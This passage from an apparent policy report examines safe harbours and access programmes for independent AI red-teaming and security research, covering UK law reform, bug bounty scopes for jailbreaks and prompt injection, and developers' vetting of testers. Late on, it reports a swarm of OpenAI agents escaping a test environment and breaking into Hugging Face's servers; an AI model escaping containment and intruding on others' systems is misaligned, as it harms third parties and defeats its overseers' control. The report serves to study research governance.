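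The plan would protect an equally narrow range of conduct. The defence would cover only the scanning of internet-connected systems, and researchers would have to stop as soon as they identified a vulnerability. They could not check that it was real or find out how serious it was. System owners routinely want such proof before they act, so a report that complied with the law might achieve nothing. Companies such as Shodan and Censys already scan the internet continuously from outside Britain.

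The British plan would give 300 people the certainty of accreditation, for an activity that carries little risk. It would exclude every foreign researcher, including a professor in the EU with an excellent record. Experts told The Record that it was a "pay to play" model that could shut out bug bounty hunters, academics, hobbyists and people at smaller firms, who report a large share of the world's vulnerabilities. Jen Ellis, an independent adviser to the government, said that tying the defence to certificates would "criminalise the individual, not the act".

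The government worries that a broad defence would give malicious actors legal cover. It also has a point about competence, since a motive test would protect a well-meaning beginner who crashed a hospital's computers, but its response is crude. Computer Weekly's *CyberUK 2026* (2026) reports that the CyberUp Campaign has proposed a defence with four pillars. In earlier versions of its framework, a court would consider whether the likely benefit outweighed the harm, whether the action was proportionate, what the person intended, and whether they were competent to do it.

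Under that approach, a chartered professional could cite the charter as evidence of competence, and a hobbyist could cite ten years of accepted vulnerability reports. Section 1201(g) likewise treats training and experience as one factor among several. The drawback is that nobody knows for certain who qualifies until a court has weighed the evidence. A government that wanted both breadth and certainty could let chartered researchers qualify automatically and require everyone else to prove their competence.

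The Home Office told The Record in May that it would keep working with the industry while refining the proposal. In late June, *Policy Pulse* still described the defence as limited to scanning by chartered British nationals. It warned that, if Parliament passed the plan unchanged, accreditation would in effect become a licence to do lawful research. The proposal also does not address AI agents, which now do much of the work of finding flaws. If an agent scans a network overnight, its owner may not count as conducting the test "personally". Computer Weekly quotes an industry response calling a public-interest defence the minimum defenders need to use AI tools with legal certainty.

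### Learning afterwards who qualified

Under a conduct test, the unaffiliated American and the nonprofit laboratory in India can begin work on the same day as the professor. How sure they can be that they qualify depends largely on how the test is worded. Researchers can check whether they sent a report within 24 hours, but they cannot be sure a judge will agree that their environment was "designed to avoid" harm, or that they acted "solely" for security when the work also helped them finish a doctorate.

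The evidence suggests good-faith rules have reduced this fear but not removed it. The American exemption and the charging policy had been in place for years when Pisaniello and colleagues found that researchers were keeping flaws secret, but neither measure affects the contracts that worried those researchers most. The founder of Bugcrowd, a company that runs bug bounty programmes, told Alger in 2024 that the DMCA was still a weapon against researchers.

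British researchers have had to rely on informal assurances. One told The Record that they had admitted to a senior police officer that their company had accessed a criminal's network during an investigation. The officer told them not to worry, because prosecutors would consider the public interest. The officer may well have been right, but a company cannot get insurance or instruct its staff based on such an assurance. Industry bodies say that some British firms already send sensitive research through countries with clearer laws. The American charging policy is a better assurance because it is written and public, but it also depends on prosecutors' restraint.

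There is little sign that dishonest people have exploited the open approach. British industry groups say that Germany, France, the Netherlands, Belgium and the United States all have less restrictive rules, and that none has reported difficulty in prosecuting cybercriminals as a result. These groups want the law changed, so their claim is not enough on its own. The renewals of the American security exemption are stronger evidence. Copyright owners could object every three years since 2015, and in 2026 they raised no meaningful opposition. Someone would probably have spoken up if criminals had been using the exemption to avoid liability.

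One reason these laws protect anyone acting in good faith may be that a conduct test gives a dishonest person nothing in advance. An impostor who becomes a vetted researcher receives data, while one who claims good faith gets only an argument to use in court and must support it with a record of what they did. Extortion, stolen data or an unreported flaw would usually defeat the claim.

A good-faith requirement works less well against model extraction. A court can examine a researcher's conduct only after the queries have ended, when a competitor may already have a working copy of the model. If the competitor is outside the court's jurisdiction, losing the exemption will hardly matter to it. Security research laws have worked well mostly where a researcher found a flaw that the owner could fix, but a developer cannot undo the copying of a model.

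## Proposed safe harbours for independent AI testing

Good-faith laws limit what prosecutors can do to a researcher, but they don't stop developers from closing the researcher's account. Developers could offer wider protection themselves. In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues asked them to promise not to sue good-faith researchers (a legal safe harbour) or suspend their accounts (a technical safe harbour). Both promises would cover research on any flaw in a released model, including any output that the developer's usage policy forbids. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for such protection (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, 2024).

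### Seven developers' policies in early 2024

Longpre and colleagues compared the published policies of seven developers. The table gives their findings on legal protection and on how each company treated users it accused of breaking its rules.

| Developer | Legal promise to researchers | Did it explain how it enforced its rules? | Did it give users a reason? | Could users appeal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
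| OpenAI | Security research and "academic model safety research" | Yes | No | Yes |
| Google | None | No | Partly | No |
| Anthropic | Security research only | Yes | No | No |
| Inflection | None | No | Partly | Yes |
| Meta | Security and privacy research only | No | No | No |
| Midjourney | None | No | No | Yes |
| Cohere | None, although it allowed adversarial testing if testers reported the results | No | No | No |

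No developer offered a full legal safe harbour for research outside security. OpenAI came closest, after widening its promise when it read an early draft of "A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming". The paper still describes the promise's scope as ambiguous, and the word "academic" in it may exclude hobbyists. Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide who was acting in good faith, so a researcher could follow every published rule and still be unsure of protection.

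The authors knew of researchers whose accounts OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection or Midjourney had suspended, but withheld most of the details to protect them. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, suspended accounts most often. It repeatedly suspended the artist Reid Southen, a co-author, without warning or explanation after he showed that its model could closely imitate copyrighted images. Suspensions without refunds soon cost hundreds of dollars, and bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open a new account.

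It is unclear how common such suspensions were. The authors relied on informal discussions with colleagues, which left out anyone too worried to start testing, and they described OpenAI's enforcement as often lax. Still, uncertainty about enforcement affected what people studied. Many researchers waited to see what happened to others, and some had reason to choose milder attacks or to test text instead of images.

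### The promise not to sue

Under the proposed legal safe harbour, a developer would declare good-faith research "authorized" under the CFAA, make no claim under the DMCA, and waive any terms of service that prohibited the work. If someone else sued the researcher, the developer would state that the research was in good faith. In return, researchers would test only the systems the developer had listed, avoid harming users, report flaws promptly, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

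Researchers would not have to apply for protection. The proposal follows a 2022 plan for social media research in which protection depends on the conditions of access, not on who gets access. A hobbyist and a professor would therefore have the same protection, as they do under statutory good-faith rules. If the developer disputed a researcher's good faith, the researcher would have to justify the work afterwards, in court if necessary. Longpre and colleagues considered it most important that the developer should not have sole discretion over whether the researcher acted in good faith.

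A company's promise does not bind prosecutors, and in some countries it is illegal to knowingly generate certain images or videos, even to test a model. The paper recommended that governments issue guidance on such testing and protect it by law where appropriate.

### The promise not to suspend accounts

Judging conduct afterwards works badly for account suspensions, because a developer has to decide whether to suspend an account while the prompts are still arriving, and a researcher's jailbreak attempts look much like a criminal's. OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a guide for API customers, describes an automated system that sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk. If an organisation repeatedly sends high-risk requests, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, OpenAI cuts off the whole organisation's access to the model.

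A developer can exempt researchers from such a system only if it can identify them. Longpre and colleagues proposed that universities, nonprofits or government bodies, rather than developers, should review applicants, because they thought that companies favoured people with connections to their staff. Each reviewing organisation would receive its own API keys, approve its own network of researchers and take responsibility for any misuse through those keys. The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), an American programme that shares companies' computing resources with researchers, would help choose these organisations. The University of Michigan had already played a similar role in social media research, as an intermediary for access to Meta's user data.

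The authors offered an alternative for developers unwilling to share control. Such a developer would choose applicants itself, but it would publish its criteria, answer by a deadline, give reasons and let suspended researchers appeal. In an appendix, the authors sketched a system that combines advance registration with appeals:

1. Before starting, the researcher submits a form giving their name, API key, institution, timetable and research topic, including any subjects that would break the usage policy.
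2. If the developer's monitoring flags the account, the developer looks for a matching form. If there is none, it can suspend the account.
3. If there is a form, the developer checks whether the researcher belongs to a recognised research institution, whether the prompts fit the plan, and whether there is evidence that the researcher broke the disclosure rules.
4. If the researcher passes these checks but the developer is still worried, it can suspend the account and must then explain why to the institution or the researcher's supervisor.
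5. The researcher can appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, under a fair time limit such as 30 days.

The third step brings back the status test that the legal safe harbour avoids. An unaffiliated researcher in the United States could have the developer's promise not to sue and still lose their account halfway through the study. The list of recognised institutions need not be narrow. The proposal suggested major universities around the world and groups with a record of trusted research, such as EleutherAI and Masakhane, which works on African languages. An established nonprofit laboratory in India might get onto it, but a new one would have no record to show.

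### Weak points of independent review

The paper does not say who would pay the reviewers. According to the paper, partner organisations would help with reviews in exchange for wider participation in testing, and developers already donate credits through NAIRR. Such donations could compromise the reviewers' independence, because a university whose researchers depend on free credits from OpenAI has a reason to turn down a study that would embarrass OpenAI. Public funding, or a common fund that every developer paid into, would reduce the problem.

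Reviewers would also have reasons to be too strict. A partner organisation that approved a stranger would be responsible for any misuse but gain little if the research went well. It would probably prefer its own staff and people they knew, much as the authors say developers do.

The authors argue that delegation would let many more people take part, but they do not estimate how many applications the partners could handle. If 2,000 people applied in a year and each review took four hours, the work would occupy about five full-time staff. That seems manageable if several universities share it, but not if NAIRR's partners have to fit it around their other work. OpenAI's *Sharing & publication policy* warns applicants for subsidised research access that the volume of requests causes delays, and says the company will contact only those it selects. Reviewing a plan to test prompts should be quicker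 than reviewing a data request under the Digital Services Act, which is slow, but reviewers would still need to understand the risks of the proposed attacks.

The paper acknowledges that its approach could have "severe limitations" if developers chose only a few partners or left out critical organisations. Partly for this reason, it proposes that NAIRR help form the network. But as long as the commitment is voluntary, a developer can refuse a partner it dislikes.

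One proposal is for NAIRR's partner organisations to help hear appeals from researchers who lose access, but a partner may have approved the researcher in the first place or depend on the developer's credits. A developer could also refer a difficult appeal to the researcher's department, to check that the university stands by the work, but a researcher without a department would have nobody to vouch for them. Even a fair appeal might come too late. OpenAI's automated system can end access after about a week, so a researcher who waited 30 days for a decision could miss most of a short project. If a partner's researchers shared one OpenAI account, a single project could cause all the others to lose access.

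### Malicious users who claim to be researchers

A developer's strongest reason to refuse a safe harbour is that malicious users will claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection depends on obeying the law and the disclosure rules, so anyone who misuses the model loses that protection. This is a good answer for the promise not to sue, because an impostor gains as little in advance as they would under the good-faith laws.

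The answer is weaker for the promise not to suspend accounts, because an impostor benefits for as long as the account stays open. Someone with a university email address could submit a plausible plan and use the model for something else. Registration limits the damage, since the developer can compare the prompts with the plan and suspend the account if they differ. But under the proposal, the developer can suspend even a researcher who passes every check. That power makes the promise less risky for developers but less valuable to honest researchers, who might lose weeks of work before an appeal succeeded.

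Klyman and colleagues go further, claiming that "safety testing does not entail additional safety risks" because foreign adversaries would find the same flaws anyway. This is too strong. A published jailbreak can help people who could not have found it themselves, and a 90-day delay protects the public only if the developer can fix the flaw in that time. The March paper was more cautious, conceding that expanding access makes it harder to ensure everyone follows the disclosure rules and that the trade-offs needed more empirical analysis.

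### The proposal to Congress

Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre presented the idea to legislators in a June 2024 memo for the Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation. They reported that some companies supported a safe harbour, but that many corporate lawyers were wary of offering one without a legal obligation. Several companies had indicated that they would not change their policies until the government required it.

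The memo recommended that Congress extend a safe harbour in the proposed Platform Accountability and Transparency Act. The bill would protect research on social media platforms, a term that probably excludes services such as OpenAI's API. A statutory safe harbour could bind developers that had refused to offer one voluntarily. However, the memo includes no draft wording, only a statement that the safe harbour would protect research that follows strict rules on good faith. It does not specify who would decide whether research meets those rules.

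They did draft wording for a second request, to expand a Defense Department bug bounty to "unsafe model behaviors in addition to security vulnerabilities". The expanded bounty would apply only to models the department was integrating into its operations, and the draft does not say who could take part.

The memo also responds to the point that academics already publish a great deal of jailbreak research. Klyman and colleagues say much of it comes from laboratories with direct connections to the companies they assess, while thousands of less well-connected researchers may be unwilling to take the risk. Longpre mentioned another fear in a talk, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*. People who upset a developer may hurt their chances of a job there, and neither safe harbour would change that.

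### HackerOne's standard promise

HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programmes for other organisations, had asked the Justice Department how the department's charging policy applied to AI research. According to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, the company turned to industry when it received no further guidance. In January 2026, it published a safe harbour for AI research that any of its customers can adopt (HackerOne, 2026).

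An organisation that adopts this safe harbour promises not to sue good-faith researchers or report them, even if they bypass technical protections. It also exempts them "on a limited basis" from terms of service that would interfere with the research. The safe harbour sets no conditions on employer, degree or nationality, so an unaffiliated researcher can qualify. The researcher must report the research while the programme is active, and it must concern a system the organisation owns or controls. A company that builds a chatbot on OpenAI's model could therefore permit attacks on its own software, but not on the underlying model.

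HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* covers research into "a potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome". "Unintended outcome" probably includes biased or harmful answers, which older definitions of security research may leave out. The definition also omits the word "solely", which appears in the American copyright exemption and in HackerOne's own safe harbour for security research. A doctoral student who tests a model partly to finish a thesis is therefore less likely to be excluded, but must still use the results primarily to promote security or safety.

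The statement addresses model extraction separately. Its examples of conduct that may not count as good faith include training a model "to create a competing product or service", but training a small model only to learn why certain jailbreaks succeed seems to be allowed. Researchers who are unsure should ask the developer first, which again gives it some influence over the study.

HackerOne advises organisations not to decide alone whether somebody acted in good faith, and not to withdraw protection retroactively. If the two sides disagree, they should look to best practices and standards. No independent body settles the dispute, so a researcher might still need to go to court to enforce the promise. The statement also does not commit the organisation to keeping accounts open. Waiving the terms removes one reason to suspend a tester, but an automated filter may block the account anyway.

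Adoption is voluntary. New programmes on HackerOne include its security safe harbour by default, but organisations have to choose the one for AI.

### Which flaws developers want to hear about

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined how 264 AI companies handled reports of flaws up to August 2025. More than a third had no public way to report a flaw, and only 18% mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Of the policies that mentioned AI flaws, 67% contained some form of safe harbour clause, compared with 18% of those that didn't.

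| Kind of flaw | Times accepted | Times excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection (hiding instructions in text that a model reads) | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements presented as fact) | 1 | 6 |

The numbers are small, but they suggest companies are keener to hear about flaws that threaten their own property than about flaws that mainly affect other people. Piao and colleagues think companies accept reports of model extraction because it puts their intellectual property at risk. Google excludes jailbreaks partly because each one "impacts a user's own session" and may be impossible to prevent completely, but it has a separate channel for reports of abuse risks. Meta excludes problems that nobody can reproduce consistently. Microsoft publishes a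 severity scale for AI flaws.

Google's and Meta's reasons make sense for deciding which reports to reward, but they are poor reasons to deny a researcher legal protection. A company can decline to pay for a jailbreak and still promise not to sue the person who found it. Companies confuse these two decisions when they limit a safe harbour clause to research that follows the rules of a bounty programme.

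### Current rules at Anthropic and OpenAI

Under the rules of its public bug bounty, as of May 2026, Anthropic promises not to take legal action against people who, in its "sole determination", make a good-faith effort to find and disclose vulnerabilities under its policy. Jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations are out of scope, although Anthropic asks people to email it about them. It is unclear whether the legal promise covers someone who finds a jailbreak and reports it by email. Anthropic also runs a separate programme on HackerOne for security researchers who find possible jailbreaks related to cyberattacks in its Fable 5 model.

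The public bounty requires testers to register but not to belong to an institution. They must open their accounts with a HackerOne email address and label their requests with their HackerOne name. They must not live in a country "that has been sanctioned by the United States Government", though the rules do not specify whether this includes countries where only some companies are sanctioned. Testers must also wait for Anthropic's written confirmation before they publish, and the rules set no limit on that wait like the 90 days in the 2024 proposal.

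The labels let a developer identify testers without asking where they work. They would not prove that a tester was honest, but a developer could combine them with a record of accepted reports, which a hobbyist can build as well as a professor. However, Anthropic uses the labels to investigate and confirm reports, and does not promise to keep labelled accounts open.

In March, OpenAI (2026) launched a public bounty programme for safety flaws. Researchers apply to join, and the programme covers attacks that hijack an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks for a user) if they work at least half the time. It also covers leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information and ways of evading account bans. Jailbreaks are out of scope except in private campaigns, such as one on biological risks that OpenAI has made permanent.

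For everyone else, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards", as did an earlier version. The policies do not define unsolicited testing, and they permit "model evaluation and benchmarking" within limits. OpenAI's publication policy also welcomes research on its models' weaknesses and safety problems. A cautious reader might conclude that measuring bias with ordinary questions is allowed, but that trying to defeat the model's refusals requires an invitation.

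OpenAI may also grant "specific partners" exceptions to some of its bans. It considers who the partner is, what they propose to do and which safeguards they have. Each exception covers only the approved partner and use, so a second laboratory would need its own exception to repeat the study.

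## Access programmes in which developers choose the researchers

OpenAI's exceptions for approved partners are part of a wider system in which developers give chosen outsiders something ordinary customers don't get, such as free credits, paid testing work or a model with weaker safeguards. The developer writes the criteria, checks the applicants and can end the access. Developers give the most powerful models to people who want to use them as tools, for example to find flaws in other companies' software, and usually give much less to people who want to study the models themselves.

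### Free credits for studying public models

OpenAI's Researcher Access Program subsidises research on AI safety and AI's effects on society. According to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, applicants must live in a country where OpenAI offers its API and have an active affiliation with a university, another research organisation or a nonprofit that does research. OpenAI checks that the applicant and institution are genuine and that the proposal fits the programme's priorities. It reviews applications four times a year, and successful applicants then wait about four to six weeks for their credits.

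The grant is worth up to $1,000, lasts a year and covers only public models. For comparison, at the prices in *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for its most capable public model, $1,000 would buy about 25,000 answers of 1,000 tokens (word fragments) each, ignoring the smaller cost of the prompts. That is enough for many academic studies. But recipients aren't clearly allowed to do anything that OpenAI forbids its paying customers to do.

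OpenAI invites proposals on how people could misuse its systems and on "red teaming", which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. But its ban on unsolicited safety testing still applies to researchers with credits, and it is unclear whether approving a red-teaming proposal counts as soliciting the tests. Researchers who lose their accounts can appeal through the help centre, but the FAQ mentions no appeal for rejected applicants. OpenAI refers applicants to its sharing and publication policy for publication terms.

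OpenAI says it especially wants to support researchers with limited financial and institutional resources, but the affiliation rule excludes those who have no institution. Researchers who change universities can't transfer their credits and have to apply again.

Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program gives free credits for research on AI safety and alignment (making AI systems act as their designers intend). It does not include Anthropic's nonpublic or experimental models. According to Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?*, the company receives thousands of applications a month and reviews them on the first Monday of each month.

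In 2024, Anthropic asked applicants for their institution, role, professional profiles and most relevant alignment research, but for only two or three sentences about their plan. Reviewers therefore learned much more about the person than about the project. This may be the only practical way to sort thousands of applications, but it favours people who have already published.

### Testers whom OpenAI hires

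OpenAI also runs a network of outside red teamers, selected through applications. CyberScoop reports that the company commissions each test and decides which members to use, some for as little as five to ten hours a year. Members therefore have no general right to test OpenAI's models. If a biologist in the network is worried about a new model, OpenAI can assign the testing to someone else or not commission it. The arrangement resembles consultancy, and it can bring in expertise that the company lacks, but OpenAI chooses which questions the members investigate.

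### Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for security work

OpenAI places fewer restrictions on approved security researchers through a programme that began in February 2026 as Trusted Access for Cyber. The programme is now called Daybreak and has two tiers, Blue and Red, and both individuals and organisations can apply. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that checking members' identities and professional uses won't prevent all misuse.

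Individuals must show government identification. Since 1 September they have also needed a hardware-backed passkey, which makes an account harder to steal, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Members without a passkey go back to ordinary access.

Besides requiring proof of identity, OpenAI weighs the risks, the intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". A large security firm can easily show this ability, but a hobbyist who maintains one small program might struggle to do so.

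In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a user complained that the programme rejected them even though the identity check had succeeded. The user said that Anthropic had approved them instantly for its equivalent programme, and that OpenAI's support staff told them there was no way to escalate the case. One complaint doesn't show how often this happens, but an independent appeal would have let this user contest the rejection.

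OpenAI is more selective in biology. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for "select institutions" that already have service agreements with the company, so a laboratory has to be a customer before it can get the less restricted version.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. The project gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had withheld from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Newswav's *Anthropic expands access to powerful Mythos AI model*, the project began with about 50 partners, mostly American companies. They included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, and the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. By late May the partners had found more than 10,000 serious weaknesses.

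In June, Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, including hospitals and companies in power, water and communications. Capital Brief's *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations, Australia among new partners* reports that an unnamed source gave the Financial Times a list of countries that includes Britain, Canada, several EU members, India, Japan and South Korea. The Financial Times also reported that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency had received access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Anthropic did not name the new partners. A spokesperson told iTnews only that access was "tightly scoped" to organisations that defend critical infrastructure or run systems in core sectors.

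Anthropic defended the restriction by saying that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong and precise enough for a general release. That is a good reason to limit access. It also makes sense to start with companies whose software runs on millions of computers, because each flaw they fix protects many people. Anthropic planned to admit more infrastructure providers, maintainers of critical open-source software and safety testers.

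It is harder to tell whether Anthropic chose fairly among the organisations that could have used Mythos well. Longpre and colleagues warned in 2024 that developers favour people with connections to their staff, and some of the first partners had close business ties to Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell Claude through their cloud services, but they also run some of the world's most important software, so any fair selection would probably have included them. The smaller organisations admitted in June would be a better test of favouritism, but Anthropic has kept their names private.

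Outsiders also had no standard way to apply for access to Mythos at first. In June, Anthropic told Axios that it was working on one but had no clear timeline. Its existing Cyber Verification Program covered only its less capable Opus and Sonnet models. DIGIT reported that in June the US government also used export controls, later lifted, to restrict foreign access to Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview.

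### Applying for Mythos 5.2

Anthropic opened applications for Mythos in October, when it merged Glasswing into an expanded Cyber Verification Program. In November it released Claude Fable 5.2 to the public and Claude Mythos 5.2 to approved users. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Applicants for Mythos go through the cyber programme or a separate one for life sciences.

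Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a guide for applicants, describes three tiers. All of them include Mythos 5.2.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking whether flaws are real | Authorised simulated attacks and writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
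| Who can apply? | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum number of users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |
| Does the US government take part in the review? | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Yes |

Individuals need a paid account and government photo identification, and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations provide their legal name, address and registration number. Universities and nonprofits can apply as organisations. Anthropic keeps participants' data to look for misuse, although some organisations are exempt.

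An unaffiliated researcher can therefore use the strongest model that Anthropic offers, which is more than the EU's vetted-researcher rules allow. But only organisations can apply for Red Team Access. A testing firm can support its application with a single recent credit in the CVE system, the public catalogue of known software flaws, while an individual with 50 such credits can't apply alone. Anthropic has some reason to prefer organisations, because it requires background checks and company-controlled devices for this tier, but it could let experienced individuals meet equivalent conditions.

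The evidence requirements for Red Team Access also suit industry better than universities. They describe in-house red teams, testing firms and government teams. The guide allows universities to apply, but a university laboratory that studies new methods of attack doesn't fit neatly into any of these groups. The EU's copyright definition, by contrast, favours universities over industry.

Anthropic publishes no list of countries whose researchers it excludes from the programme. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* says the company considers an organisation's legal environment and the risk that someone could divert the technology or compel the organisation to share it. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These are real risks, but an honest laboratory can do little about its country's laws, and Anthropic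 doesn't specify how much risk it will accept.

Rejected applicants can apply again after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence. The current guide mentions no appeal and no commitment to give reasons, so an applicant may have to guess what to change. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

Glasswing members moved into the Specialized tier without needing new approval for current models. Anthropic had selected these organisations before there was a standard application, and they now have its least restricted access. Newcomers to the tier need an in-depth review involving the US government.

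Less is public about the life sciences route. In August, Anthropic said it was working with the US government to set up a programme for life sciences professionals and had enrolled the first participants. It was clearer about who qualified for a separate offer of subsidised plans for scientists, which required a principal investigator (the head of a research group) at an academic or nonprofit institution.

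### Studying the model itself

The Cyber Verification Program is meant for security work on software and networks, and its guide does not list research on Claude among the permitted uses. A psychologist studying whether Mythos flatters its users would not fit either verification programme. TrustList's directory entry *Claude Mythos 5.2* confirms that organisations doing general knowledge work have no route to the model. Even an approved security team gets weaker safeguards only for cybersecurity, and Anthropic's usage policy still applies in full.

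Fable 5.2 is not always a good substitute for Mythos in research. When its safeguards flag a cybersecurity question, most Claude applications send it to an older model, Opus 4.8, and flagged biology questions go to Opus 5. A team that measured Fable's knowledge of cyberattacks through one of these applications could partly be measuring Opus 4.8. API customers configure this fallback themselves, which should help a careful team avoid the mistake, but the team still wouldn't see how Fable answers without its safeguards.

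Anthropic has given a few outsiders better terms for research on how people use Claude. It let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and two laboratories, one at Stanford and one at Oxford, analyse about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Each group chose its own questions, but none saw the raw conversations. The contracts allowed Anthropic to review the results only for accuracy, users' privacy, confidential information and information that could help people break its usage policies. The groups were free to publish findings that were inconvenient for the company, according to Anthropic's report on the project.

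These are good publication terms, though a company that wanted to interfere could interpret "confidential information" and "accuracy" broadly. The terms also protect only research the company has already agreed to support. A group that publishes a paper that embarrasses the company has no right to take part in the next project.

### Why developers might be the right people to choose

Before a model's release, its developer usually knows the most about what it can do. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos took only 31 minutes to write an exploit for a known flaw in the core of Windows, according to Axios. A regulator would have needed access to the model and expert staff to discover this, and by then the company might already have had to decide which researchers to admit.

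Developers can also act much faster than the regulators who vet researchers under the Digital Services Act. Glasswing's partners found those 10,000 weaknesses in less than two months. The comparison is a little unfair to regulators, who must write decisions they can defend in court. Anthropic can aim to decide in two days partly because it doesn't have to justify a refusal to anyone. It can also monitor approved users and cut off anyone who misuses the model, without waiting for a hearing.

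Another argument for developer control is that the developer bears the consequences of a bad choice. If an approved user attacked a hospital with Mythos, Anthropic could face lawsuits, new restrictions and a loss of customers, although the hospital's patients would suffer more. This gives Anthropic a strong reason to check applicants carefully. Wrongly rejecting a researcher does Anthropic very little harm, because nobody finds out what that researcher would have discovered. A developer that considered only its own interests would therefore be too strict with strangers, though it might be more lenient with important customers.

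These arguments are strongest when researchers use the model to examine somebody else's software. Anthropic has no obvious reason to hide a flaw in a water company's network, and each discovery is good publicity for Mythos. But when the research might show that Claude is unsafe, Anthropic has a direct interest in the result. Its expertise is useful for judging the experiment's risks, but it shouldn't make the final decision about who may run it.

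### Friendly researchers and dependent evaluators

A developer that wants to exclude a critic can usually give another reason for rejecting the application. OpenAI, for example, can decide that a proposal doesn't fit its research priorities, and the applicant would find it almost impossible to prove that the real reason was an earlier paper criticising the company. Vague criteria and the lack of an appeal make this easier. Before they apply, researchers who know this may already avoid subjects that could embarrass the developer.

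Approved evaluators have a similar problem. An organisation that specialises in testing frontier models needs access to the next model, so it might delay a critical report, soften its wording or leave out a test that the developer would dislike. These effects are hard to measure because a softened conclusion looks the same as an honest finding that the problem is mild. Evaluators also have a reason to resist this pressure, since readers would not trust a favourable report from an organisation known to be lenient with developers.

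OpenAI's dismissal of three members of its safety team, reported on 1 October 2026, raised a related concern about the employees on whom outside evaluators depend. In July, OpenAI had revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It asked METR to investigate independently, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Of the three people dismissed, Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, Mikita Balesni also worked on the company's investigation, and Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

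OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told Forlini, a reporter at Fortune, that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. It has not published the specific reasons.

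The researchers gave a different account in a joint letter and in posts on X. In *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, Forlini (2026) reports Korbak's claim that OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. According to the letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. The three also deny leaking concerns about one of OpenAI's models to the press.

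The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. A company that lets outsiders investigate a security incident needs rules about what its staff may share, and breaking them could justify dismissal. But if Korbak's account is accurate, a developer can weaken an outside investigation without changing the evaluator's contract, because employees who fear for their jobs will answer fewer questions. The letter describes current staff as afraid to speak up and warns that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access. Neither side suggests that METR softened its report.

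### Little evidence on who gets in

OpenAI's FAQ and Anthropic's guide for cyber applicants give no figures on how many people apply or are accepted, by country or type of institution. For Glasswing, the only public details are approximate totals, some sectors, a few company names and a list of countries from one unnamed source. None of this shows whether a university in India has the same chance of acceptance as one in California, or whether a developer's critics are accepted less often than its customers.

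Approval rates could help identify possible favouritism, but they would not prove it on their own, since weaker applications should fail more often. If a programme approved 60% of applicants from American universities and 10% from Indian ones, an independent reviewer could compare a sample of the rejected applications with the successful ones. OpenAI already requires researchers to give an affiliation, and Anthropic asks organisations for their address, so both companies could publish basic totals with little effort.

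## Licensed auditors and approved evaluators

Better statistics would show how developers choose researchers, but developers would still make the choice. Under a licensing system, a government decides which organisations are fit to examine frontier developers, and the developers must by law open their records to those organisations. Licensed organisations see far more than ordinary researchers do, but few could get a licence, and researchers without one may gain very little.

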